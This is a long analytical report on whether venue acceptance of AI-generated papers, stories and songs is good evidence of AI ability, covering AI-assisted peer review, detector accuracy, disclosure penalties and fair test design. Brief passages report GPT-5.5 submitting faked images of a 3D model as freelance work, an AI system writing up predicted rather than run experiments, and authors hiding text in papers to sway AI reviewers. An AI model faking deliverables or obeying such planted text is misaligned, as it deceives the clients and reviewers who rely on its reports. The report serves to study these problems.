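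The last row comes from a sample of 1,000 reviews by people whom the conference had randomly assigned to one of the two rules. Its result is similar to Pangram's finding that more than half of ICLR's reviews showed signs of AI. Most of the gap between 21% and 1% therefore comes from the method of counting, and there is little reason to think that ICML's reviewers used AI much less than ICLR's. The 1% is also a share of all ICML reviews, including those by reviewers who were allowed to use some AI.

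The share of reviews in which AI judged the paper is between the two figures, or possibly above both. Among survey respondents who were allowed limited use, 14.8% said they had used AI to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 16.2% to draft an outline or part of the review. Both uses broke the rules, so respondents may have underreported them even though the survey was anonymous.

The survey also gives direct evidence that overload leads to delegation. Reviewers who admitted questionable use often blamed their workload, and some mentioned "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load". They may prefer this excuse to others, but it is consistent with the numbers.

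### Allowing AI hardly changed the scores

ICML also ran an experiment on the two rules. For 16,877 papers, authors had agreed to let reviewers make limited use of AI. The conference moved 1,686 of these papers, chosen at random, to reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Kim and colleagues found that the moved papers scored an average of 3.31 on a scale of 1 to 6, compared with 3.32 for the rest. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others.

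A second comparison used 940 papers that had reviews from people randomly assigned to one rule and from people randomly assigned to the other. The two groups' average scores for the same paper differed by 0.002 points.

Reviews were about 7% longer when the rules allowed some AI use, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. Length may explain part of the higher rating. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators preferred reviews padded with text that added no useful information, so surface cues can mislead area chairs too.

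The experiment tested a rule that many people ignored, which makes the effect of AI itself harder to estimate. Pangram's detector rated 59% of the reviews of the moved papers as human-written, compared with 37% of the reviews of the other papers. Because that gap is 22 percentage points, if AI use affected the scores, the effect on each review that switched would be four to five times the score difference between the two groups. Within the margin of error, AI use could still have raised a review's score by up to about a quarter of a point.

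The quality of decisions could also change while the average score stayed the same. If AI made reviewers kinder to weak papers and harsher to strong ones, the conference could accept different papers even with the average still at 3.3 and the acceptance rate unchanged. The spread of scores was nearly the same in both groups, which is evidence against a large change of this kind. But nobody knows which papers deserved to get in, so the experiment could measure reviewers' leniency but not their error rates.

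AI could even reduce errors, because unaided reviewers miss a lot. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews noticed a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. AAAI, the general AI conference, tried an official AI reviewing system for its 2026 edition. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, 2026) reports that the system was much better at detecting scientific weaknesses than a simple AI-generated review. The comparison was only with another AI reviewer, but it suggests that a carefully built system may catch more than a tired reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot.

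### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) ran a simulation in which an AI system wrote papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions. An AI reviewer accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. But when human judges compared 15 pairs of papers, they preferred the human-written one in 57% of cases and the AI-written one in 33%.

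Those 15 pairs had the largest gaps between the AI reviewer's scores, so they probably show the reviewer's worst performance. The AI system also hadn't run any experiments. It wrote up results it had predicted, which is hard to detect from a manuscript.

In a smaller but more convincing test from the same study, Li and colleagues had a language model reword human-written papers without changing their content. After it had reworded 40% of the text, the average score from the AI reviewer rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6. Since the research was the same, the increase must come from the style, which an author can change this way with almost no effort.

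Real reviews give a less worrying picture. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. At ICLR, reviews with substantial AI text scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than human-written reviews did, on a ten-point scale, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, which looks like favouritism.

But AI-assisted papers were more often weak, making up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the highest. AI-assisted reviews were also more lenient towards weak papers. When the researchers compared the two kinds of review of the same paper, the AI-assisted reviews scored ordinary papers 0.24 points higher and AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher. The difference between those two bonuses is small enough to be due to chance, but the highest-rated group included only 29 AI-assisted papers, so a modest bias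 could have gone unnoticed.

If an AI system's papers are mostly weak, they get better scores than they deserve whether reviewers favour AI or are lenient to weak papers in general.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers without human involvement, and it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. One such review seldom gets a bad paper accepted. If three people give a paper a 4 and a fourth reviewer submits the model's 6.5, the average rises only to about 4.6. The review is more likely to change the outcome for a paper just below the acceptance threshold.

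Leniency varies widely between models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model, and 44 of 192 by people. Results for one model may therefore not apply to the next one reviewers use.

These findings are compatible with the near-zero effect at ICML. An earlier analysis of ICLR, which *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites, found that AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper. A difference of that size would be well within the ICML experiment's margin of error. It could also arise because lenient reviewers are more likely to use AI, rather than because AI raises scores.

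AI assistance has spread to the final decision too. In 2025, up to 49% of ICLR's meta-reviews contained substantial AI text, and papers with such meta-reviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than others with similar scores. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write meta-reviews by itself, it accepted only 19% of papers, while the conference had accepted 47% of the same set, so the area chairs were evidently not just following the model's verdict.

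Some authors have hidden text in their papers to sway AI reviewers, and a journal has retracted one such paper.

NeurIPS designed its own experiment for 2026, which should avoid some of the problems at ICML. It assigns volunteers at random to review each paper without AI, with a chatbot built into the reviewing site, or with the same chatbot and more structured guidance. The site logs every exchange, so the researchers will know how reviewers used the chatbot, but not how they used other tools. Area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

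### Whether reviewing has become less consistent

If overload made reviewers careless, two committees should disagree more often about the same paper. NeurIPS has measured this disagreement directly only in 2014 and 2021. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) tries to estimate it for other years using public review scores from ICLR between 2017 and 2025, when submissions grew from 489 to 11,663. The method separates reviewers' shared view of a paper's quality from their individual differences, then simulates two committees for each paper.

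The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. Disagreement rose by an estimated 0.25 percentage points a year, which could easily be chance. When every committee had two reviewers, it rose by 0.62 points a year, but about two-thirds of that rise disappeared when Huang included withdrawn papers.

This comes closest to measuring how growth affects error rates, and it offers limited reassurance. Conferences recruited more reviewers as submissions grew, which may have protected the standard. However, the method somewhat overstates consistency. In a check against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it predicted 21.9% disagreement between committees, but the actual figure was 26.6%. The data also end a year before the reviews that Pangram screened.

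Agreement among reviewers may also be becoming a worse measure of quality, because reviewers who consult the same language model could agree more often while judging less well. Errors could then become more common even if the rate of disagreement stayed the same.

With the error rates from NeurIPS, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper meets the standard by 2.8. If one decision in five were instead made at random, with a 27% chance of acceptance for every paper, then by a rough calculation papers that meet the standard would get in 44% of the time and the others 19%. Acceptance would still be evidence, but weaker, since it would multiply the odds by only 2.3. Nobody has shown that a fifth of decisions, or any particular share, have become random in this way.

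### When gatekeepers shut people out

Overload can also make gatekeepers stricter. *Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine that has helped launch award-winning writers, stopped taking submissions in February 2023 because so many AI-generated stories were arriving, according to WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023). By then, the magazine had banned the senders of 38% of that month's submissions. Its editor, Neil Clarke, found that the problem was worst at well-known magazines that pay well and are always open to submissions, because websites about making money from writing direct people to them (Willison, in *A Concerning Trend*). *Clarkesworld* paid 12 cents a word.

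While Clarkesworld was closed to submissions, it turned away everybody, including human writers whose stories it would have bought. After reopening, it received 14,805 submissions in 2025, not counting the AI-generated ones that led to bans. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports that this was about 130 more a month than in the previous year. Stories that the editors suspected of AI assistance or translation, but couldn't be sure about, also increased by about 130 a month, accounting for nearly all of the growth.

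Clarke doesn't want to spend much time investigating these stories. When the editors are uncertain, they reject the story and flag the author for closer scrutiny next time. Clarke writes that none of the suspicious stories had a chance of being accepted. That may well be true, but a magazine that rejects stories on suspicion will eventually turn away a good one, possibly by a human author whose style resembles AI.

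Conferences have adopted blanket rules as well. The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting new results, requires people to have substantially written the final text. The organisers requested evidence of substantial human engagement for 123 submissions, 12.7% of the total, which otherwise risked rejection without review. NeurIPS gives the risk to the review system as one reason for the rule.

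Other gatekeepers have slowed down or rationed attempts. Some developers report long waits at Apple's App Store, and arXiv has set a monthly cap. At ICML, where many authors also have to serve as reviewers, the response to careless reviewing affected which papers were accepted. When the hidden marker showed that 398 of these reviewers had broken their promise, the organisers rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. Some of these papers already had a full set of reviews. At the conference's overall acceptance rate of 26.6%, about 130 of the 497 would otherwise have been accepted.

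## How do detection and disclosure decide which AI successes are counted?

Anyone who wants to restrict or count AI-made work first has to identify it. They can rely on authors' disclosures or on AI detectors, but both miss some of it. Accepted works other than ordinary human work therefore fall into four groups.

| Group | What most people take it for | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed AI work | An AI success | Zochi's paper at ACL |
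| Detected AI work | An AI success, often with a scandal | *Shy Girl*, if the detector was right |
| Undetected AI work | A human success | Unknown |
| Human work wrongly flagged | An AI success, until somebody clears the author | Two winning Commonwealth stories, if the foundation was right |

### Which successes people hear about

Developers seldom announce rejections, so the acceptances they announce make AI look more reliable than it is. Detection makes AI look less reliable, because careless work is the easiest to catch. ICLR said it would reject 2026 submissions that used language models extensively without disclosing it. But it used detectors only to pick out papers for area chairs to check, and it acted only if the chairs found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. An undisclosed AI paper with sound claims and real references would probably have passed this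 check. It would probably avoid arXiv's penalty too. Authors face a one-year ban there if they leave invented references or a chatbot's remarks in a paper, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Suppose AI systems write 200 papers. People check 100 of them for errors and tidy the prose, and reviewers accept 50. Nobody checks the other 100, and reviewers accept 10. If detectors catch only the unchecked papers, AI's acceptance rate appears to be 10% when it is actually 30%. The 50 accepted papers that escaped detection also count as human work, which raises the standard against which people compare AI. The people who checked those 50 deserve only some of the credit for them.

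Authors disclose only a small share of their AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that mentioned AI writing help in the methods or acknowledgements. In early 2025, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. The real disclosure gap is probably smaller, because a few journals collect the declaration in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. The statistical method also doesn't distinguish light polishing from ghostwriting.

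More authors include an AI disclosure statement when a conference asks for one, but the statements don't reveal much. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found statements in 64% of ICLR 2026 submissions. They were usually one or two sentences long, and an identical statement appeared in 95 papers.

ICLR made the statement compulsory for 2027. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examined the statements from 160 randomly chosen submissions. None reported using no AI. In 61 papers AI had helped only with the text and similar tasks, and in 24 (15%) it had done research work largely on its own, such as running experiments. These figures are a useful sign of how common AI-led research has become at a venue meant for people, but many statements were vague. For example, an author can write that AI "helped" run the experiments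 whether it ran one or all of them.

Even when a reviewer suspects that a manuscript is AI-generated, it may never be counted as AI work. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) describes three manuscripts that journals sent him within two months and that he judged largely or substantially AI-generated. Disclosure was missing or incomplete in all three, and the editors declined to act on each of his complaints. Munger relied on his own sense of the prose, so he could be wrong about any of them. The manuscripts will count as human successes if he is right and the journals publish them.

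### Correcting a count for a detector's errors

A detector makes two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate is the share of human works that it flags as AI, and its sensitivity is the share of AI works that it catches. The flagged works are the AI works it catches plus the human works it flags by mistake. If p is the true share of AI works, then

flagged share = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

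and solving for p gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Suppose a detector flags 2% of a journal's papers, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%. The true share of AI-written papers is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. Humans wrote nearly 99% of the papers, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of those, so about half of its flags are wrong.

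The answer depends much more on the false-positive rate when AI work is rare than when it is common. If that rate were 0.1%, the true share would be 2.1% and one flag in 20 would be wrong. If the detector instead flagged 30% of papers, about one flag in 45 would be wrong even at a false-positive rate of 1%.

According to NeurIPS, Pangram flagged about 1% of accepted ICLR 2026 papers as AI-generated. How many of those flags are right depends on its false-positive rate. If the rate is 0.1%, about nine in ten are right, but if it is 1%, they could all be wrong.

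Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many authors disguise their text. Some use a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text so that detectors miss it. If half of the AI papers in the first example had gone through a humanizer and the detector caught only 3% of those, its overall sensitivity would be about 47%. The true share would then be 2.2%, twice the first estimate.

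The count also depends on whether an AI work means one that used AI in any way or one that AI mostly wrote. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of publications in the journal JAMA Network Open by March 2025. Before generative AI became common, it flagged between 0% and 2.2% each month, which gives a false-positive rate for the same journal. It flagged 40% of papers whose authors disclosed using a language model. If the false-positive rate is 1% and the detector catches 40% of papers that used AI in some way, about 26% of papers did so. If it catches 90%, which is more realistic for text that AI mostly wrote, the figure is about 11%.

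### How accurate detectors are

The best detectors are very accurate on unedited text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified 200 human texts from a public benchmark and every text the researchers generated with three recent models. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit of four detectors by University of Chicago researchers, proposes that an institution decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that rate. Chicago Booth, the university's business school, reports that only Pangram stayed within such limits on text from all four models in the audit.

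A detector that makes no errors on 200 texts could still have a false-positive rate as high as 1.5%, so a test of that size can't rule out the 1% in the worked example.

AI-edited text is much harder to detect. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half of them from before language models were in use. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract and, in a separate test, write a new one from the article. They then ran the AI versions through a humanizer. The table shows how many abstracts of each kind the detectors flagged.

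| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Abstract polished by AI | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| New abstract written by AI | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| AI versions after a humanizer | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

Many of the recent originals that the detectors flagged probably contain AI text. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. The style of the humanities alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because Pangram flagged no theology abstracts from 2013–15.

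Human-written abstracts polished by an AI were far more likely to be flagged than AI-written abstracts disguised with a humanizer. The polishing was fairly heavy because the prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose, and correcting only the grammar might trigger fewer flags. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanizer preserved the meaning, and a garbled abstract could fail review even if it wasn't flagged.

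If flags include human work that AI polished, a count of detected successes errs in the other direction, giving AI credit for research that people did. Newer detectors are designed to distinguish AI-polished text from AI-written text. *SnapJudge* (2026) introduces one that, in its developers' own test on an outside benchmark, flagged at least 90% of the AI-written reviews, at most 3% of the human reviews that AI had polished, and none of the purely human ones. Existing tools also offer a "mixed" label, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting "mixed" essays as AI use, and accepting less confident verdicts, raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold.

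### 178 position papers

The position-paper track at NeurIPS 2026 required people to have substantially written the final text, and it used a detector to enforce this rule. Authors could use AI in the research and for copy-editing, but they had to state how they used it.

Pangram splits a paper into passages and flags each one it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI text. The paper's score is the share of passages flagged. At Pangram's usual passage length of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the roughly 970 submissions had every passage flagged, compared with 8.2% the year before. A few AI sentences can be enough to get a long passage flagged, so the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words. On that stricter measure, only 2.2% had every passage flagged.

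NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review. It rejected 77 of them solely because they scored at least 0.9. Another 79 scored at least 0.8 and came from authors whose other submissions had raised suspicion, for example because they had submitted several single-author papers. The remaining 22 scored at least 0.5, and their authors had either denied using AI or left the declaration out.

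The chairs asked for evidence of human work on 123 papers, which had scored between 0.8 and 0.9 without such additional signs. Their authors could appeal with a version history showing that the ideas predated the AI edits and that people had checked the result afterwards. The announcement came out on 2 June and gave them until 15 June to reply, so it doesn't include their replies or how many were cleared.

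The chairs checked for false positives in several ways. They ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, held before ChatGPT's release, and all scored below 0.5. They also had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite passages from ten of those papers in 12 ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the permitted ones, such as proofreading and light copy-editing.

The first check is good evidence that the chairs rejected few, if any, papers written without AI. The second is weaker, because a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of edited passages would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none out of ten. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged most polished abstracts, though they tested an older version and used a prompt that demanded more rewriting. If an author polishes a whole paper in the same way, the detector could make the same error in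 nearly every passage, so a high score doesn't rule out that error.

In *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter (2026) calls it bad practice to reject a paper as AI-written based only on a detector. The chairs rejected 77 of the papers this way, though with a strict threshold. When they tested the detector on ten position papers written entirely by ChatGPT, three scored below 0.9.

These rejections are very weak evidence about the quality of the work, because no reviewer read the 178 papers. The rule concerned who wrote the prose, so it could allow AI research written up by people and exclude entirely human ideas written up by AI.

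### Whether AI-heavy papers get in less often

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop did review most of its AI-heavy papers, and accepted them much less often than papers that read as human. Arditi and colleagues used the same version of Pangram as NeurIPS and compared scores across decisions. In more than 90% of the spotlight papers, the ones the workshop singled out as its best, Pangram flagged fewer than a quarter of the passages. The share of AI text rose steadily from the spotlights to the rejected papers.

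Part of this pattern comes from the selection process. Before review, the organisers used Pangram to pick out abstracts for a closer look and a separate check to find invented references. A person then read each flagged paper and rejected only those with an incomprehensible abstract or badly fabricated references, which removed 59 of the 801 submissions. Papers with equally confusing abstracts that looked human-written did not get this check.

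Reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like AI. Leysen and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human reviewers at larger conferences gave lower scores to weak papers with detectable AI text, but not to strong ones. So AI-heavy papers at the workshop probably were worse on average. Arditi and colleagues, specialists in the subject, often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. They asked permission to publish the most AI-heavy abstracts as examples, and nearly all the writers refused.

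Scores also depended on whether a human or an AI wrote the review. For 24 heavily AI-written papers that had both kinds of review, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. This difference is much larger than the one in the conference data discussed earlier, but the sample is small.

None of this shows that AI-led research does worse. Pangram measures the style of the writing, so a paper that an agent researched and a person wrote up counts as human-written. The workshop's best papers may well have relied on coding agents for their experiments.

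### Asking authors about their own papers

TMLR, the journal that introduced annual submission quotas, has tried questioning authors about their papers instead of judging the style of the text. In August 2026 Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, picked ten papers that were heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to a call. 机器之心 reports that one paper was withdrawn, one author was too busy and another didn't turn up. The other seven calls went ahead. Shah asked what problem the paper addressed, what its symbols meant, and where it supported the results in its abstract, then moved on to technical details.

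One paper's authors answered every question. Three more could explain the general idea but struggled with the details. Another three, all sole authors, could not answer the basic questions. Two of them seemed to have almost no understanding of their papers, and the third couldn't find the paper's support for several of its main results. Two of these three authors later sent written answers, which Pangram rated as entirely AI-written.

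The questions test whether the people who sign a paper understand it and can take responsibility for it. The answers help decide whether to call a work AI-generated or AI-assisted, which a detector can't do reliably. They don't show whether the paper is correct. An author who knew nothing about a flawless AI-generated paper would fail, while the paper whose author answered every question had a major error in one of its main results. TMLR rejected that paper with an invitation to resubmit.

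All ten papers were already likely rejections, so the result can't show how many authors of accepted papers would fail. The method is also slow. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, at a journal where desk rejections have risen from about 6% of submissions in 2023 to 53%.

Shah and three colleagues have since proposed an automated version in *greCAPTCHA* (2026), with questions generated from a paper and from the author's account of their own contribution. In a trial, 31 researchers answered questions about one of their own papers and one they didn't know. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. One participant had an AI explain the entire unfamiliar paper but scored only 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own. But the test misjudged about a fifth of genuine authors even at its best setting,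 according to 机器之心, so it isn't ready to decide who gets published.

### What disclosure costs

An author who openly presents a paper as the work of an AI often can't submit it. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which set standards for many journals, ruled that AI cannot be an author. Of the 5,114 leading journals that He and Bu examined in January 2025, 3,556 allowed AI if authors disclosed it and 27 banned it. These rules are permissive for most researchers, but the authorship rule is a barrier for research that an AI did by itself, because a person has to sign the paper and answer for it.

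*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designed three psychology studies, collected data online from 288 people, analysed the results and wrote the manuscripts. Each study took it about 17 hours and cost about $114, excluding roughly $4,500 in payments to participants. Under the authorship rule, the system can't submit those manuscripts in its own name. Its developers could put their own names on them, as Intology's researchers did with Zochi's paper, but the journal would then have published a paper by human authors.

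Disclosure can also lower the rating of a work that does reach a judge. In the largest study of this effect, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Participants rated creative writing lower if they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school.

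The short-story experiment in *Know Your Author* is compatible with this, but it was too small to confirm a penalty of that size. Its readers with more positive attitudes to AI were more willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written, so the penalty may shrink as attitudes change.

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) lists experiments that found the same pattern in painting and music. People rated works lower when told that a machine had made them, in one case even though they said they couldn't tell the works apart. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites work suggesting that readers distrust AI text mainly when they believe they are looking at a mixture of human and AI writing. Editors and reviewers who receive many AI submissions look at such a mixture every day.

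Like people, language models favour text labelled as human-written. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) showed people and AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau alongside GPT-4's versions, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Both groups favoured whichever version carried the human label. In a second study, the label shifted the AI models' preferences by about 26 percentage points, regardless of which model wrote the text.

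The evidence on research papers is more mixed. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited scientific abstracts and reviewers then judged them. Reviewers accepted 77% of AI-written abstracts when the editors knew AI had written them and 71% when the editors didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, knowing a text's origin may lead people to improve it. Leysen and colleagues also cite a study in which machine-learning experts rated abstracts higher when told which ones AI had written or edited.

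Their own experiment is the most direct test of how an AI-use statement affects a conference paper's ratings, although all of its reviewers were AI systems. They took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and changed only the section on AI use. Six AI reviewers then rated the versions on a scale of 0 to 10. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision, three of the six reviewers lowered their ratings significantly, by up to 0.48 points. When it said that AI had done everything, all six lowered their ratings significantly, by 0.22 to 4.12 points.

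Leysen and colleagues also simulated a conference that accepts the top-rated 27.4% of papers. When they added a disclosure of agent use to one accepted paper at a time, the three stricter reviewers rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of these papers than when rereading them without the disclosure. Real conferences combine several reviews, and people may react differently, so these figures are only a guide. The wording may also matter, since the statement that AI had done everything was the only disclosure of AI use in which no author took responsibility.

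Reviewers who can't see the code have some reason for this caution, because audits of AI-generated papers have found many misreported results. But the acceptance rate then partly reflects what reviewers already believed about AI, so it isn't independent evidence for that belief.

The penalty gives authors a reason to understate the AI's role, especially when that role was large. The successes that would reveal the most about AI's abilities are therefore the most likely to be counted as human work, or to fail because of a rule or a label, as with songs that charts exclude. A known acceptance can still be lucky, but the number of known acceptances can understate what AI systems produce, and could even fall while the systems improve. If reviewers at ICLR 2027 react to the new compulsory statements as those three AI reviewers did, an agent's papers will be accepted less often there than equally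 good papers were when authors didn't have to disclose the agent's role.

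## When is acceptance good evidence, and what would be better?

Citing acceptances as evidence is more reasonable than the worst examples make it look. Real venues have advantages that most tests of AI lack, and anyone designing a better test should try to keep them.

### The case for acceptance

A developer that tests its own system chooses the tasks, the scoring and when to publish. A conference or a record company has no such control and little reason to favor the system. Outside human judges can also notice things that an automated judge misses. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives AI agents real freelance projects and has people judge whether a paying client would accept the results. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, reports that when the center tried an AI judge instead, the AI judge overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. In one project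 GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model itself.

Even with independent judges, the test is only partly independent, because the developer picks the venue. Sakana AI sent its papers to a workshop that welcomed negative results, and Autoscience sent its short papers to a lenient track.

Acceptance is also better evidence when the gatekeeper has something to lose and that risk depends on the ability in question. This is true of a software maintainer, who has to maintain the code they accept. A publisher may risk far more money, but that risk depends on the author's following, and peer reviewers risk very little.

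New work also has no answer key that a model could have memorised, which is an advantage over benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. The lack of an answer key doesn't guarantee that the idea is new, as Gupta and Pruthi found when they traced AI-written research documents to uncredited sources. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that has the same protection without needing a venue. Models try to discover a training technique that matches the gains from a recent human paper they have never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of those gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. So far the test covers only one technique, but its score comes from measured performance, so polished writing can't raise it.

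The case for acceptance as evidence is stronger for entertainment than for research, because a song, unlike a paper, can't please its audience and still turn out to be false. If a million people enjoy an AI system's song, the system has made music that people enjoy, and a critic who calls it bad has different taste. This view seems largely right, but it requires evidence of enjoyment, and a chart position also reflects promotion, fame, curiosity and sometimes fraud.

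A streaming service could place AI and human songs by unknown artists in playlists at random, then compare how often listeners skip them, save them or look for them later. Blind reading experiments already do something similar for prose. Some listeners would enjoy a song less if they knew AI had made it, so the service would also have to run the comparison with labels.

Acceptance can take months, by which time the system is out of date. Early in 2026, the first round of First Proof, a test of AI on research-level mathematics, had mixed results. One mathematician told Scientific American that he had expected two or three unambiguously correct solutions from public models and that ten would have been very surprising. By October, OpenAI was posting results on hundreds of open problems. A paper submitted to a journal after that first round could easily still have been waiting for a decision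 in October.

### Designing a fair test

A fair acceptance test would keep the outside judges and take the other choices away from the developer. Before generating anything, the developer would publish the venues (preferably several unrelated ones), the number of submissions, the version of the system and what counts as an acceptance. Fixing the number of submissions stops the developer from submitting until something is accepted.

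The developer would then keep a public log of every idea, draft and abandoned run, with costs. Unfinished work belongs in the log because a system that completes one project in 20 is less useful than one that completes all of them, even if their finished papers are equally good.

Next, somebody has to decide which works to submit. The simplest options are to draw them at random from everything the system finished or to let the system choose. If the developer wants experts to choose, it can submit one random batch and one batch of the experts' favourites, then compare acceptance rates to measure how much the experts' choices mattered. If 15% of the random batch and 30% of the favourites are accepted, the experts have doubled the rate.

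The test also needs human work for comparison. A venue's overall acceptance rate provides only a rough comparison, so it would be better to recruit people to work on the same topics, with a known budget and amount of time. Whom to recruit depends on the claim. If a developer says that its system performs at the level of a doctoral student, the system's papers should be compared with papers by doctoral students. Songs by the system and by people would both need to be released under unknown names, with the same marketing.

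Judges should agree to take part and know that some works are AI-generated, but not which ones. If a venue requires authors to disclose their use of AI, the organisers would have to withhold these disclosures from the judges until after the decisions. They could then ask the judges to guess which works came from AI. If the guesses are much better than chance, the judges' opinions of AI may have affected their ratings.

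After the decisions, people unconnected with the developer would check the code, data and references behind the accepted works and a random sample of the rejected ones. ScientistTwo's developers audited their own papers in roughly this way. The human papers need the same audit, because nobody knows how many of them would pass. The most useful result would be the share of each group's submissions that were accepted and also passed the audit.

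The plan should also set a date, perhaps two years later, for checking what became of the works. Otherwise the developer can follow up only when the news is good.

### How many submissions the test needs

Suppose a venue accepts 30% of human submissions, and testers want to know whether an AI system's acceptance rate is also 30% or only 15%. They could set a threshold between the average numbers of acceptances expected at the two rates. With 20 submissions, those averages are six and three, so the testers might conclude that the system's rate is 30% if at least five submissions are accepted.

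| Submissions | Acceptances needed to call it a 30% system | Chance of overrating a 15% system | Chance of underrating a 30% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 18% | 38% |
| 20 | 5 | 17% | 24% |
| 50 | 11 | 12% | 8% |
| 100 | 22 | 4% | 3% |

About 80 submissions, with a threshold of 18, reduce both errors to roughly 5%. No developer that has announced acceptances of AI-generated papers has reported close to that many submissions to one venue.

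This calculation treats the human rate of 30% as known. If researchers have to estimate it from a sample of human papers, chance affects both groups' rates, and keeping the same error rates requires about 165 papers from each group. Researchers often settle for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which requires about 120 from each.

The numbers also hold only if decisions are independent. If the testers send ten papers to each of eight venues, and decisions at the same venue have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the result grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The 80 papers then give only as much information as about 42 independent ones.

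Generating 165 papers is affordable. It would cost about $1,500 at the $9 a paper that Zhang and colleagues' coding agents cost, or about $630,000 at ScientistTwo's $3,800. Finding reviewers is harder, since the AI papers alone would need 660 reviews at four each. A workshop with 43 submissions couldn't handle that many. ICML, with more than 24,000 submissions, probably could, and its experiment on AI-assisted reviewing shows that a large conference can randomise well over a thousand papers. But volunteer reviewers already complain of too much work, so a developer that wants a test this large should pay for the reviewing.

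### What happens after acceptance

Later evidence can correct a gatekeeper's mistakes. For research, the most valuable is replication by another team. Repeating the study with new data shows whether the finding holds beyond the original experiment, which rerunning the original code cannot do. A developer can still make its record look better by inviting others to replicate only its safest results, so the replicators should choose the papers, preferably at random.

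Retractions are slower and harder to interpret. The Retraction Watch database held more than 37,000 retractions in December 2022 (Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022)) and more than 58,000 by April 2025 (Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025)). The 2022 edition links to the case of a mathematician who withdrew a preprint 24 years after first submitting it. A retraction often reveals a serious fault, but its absence may only mean that nobody looked, especially if the paper had few readers. Papers known to be AI-generated may be retracted more often than human papers of the same quality, because critics will examine them more closely.

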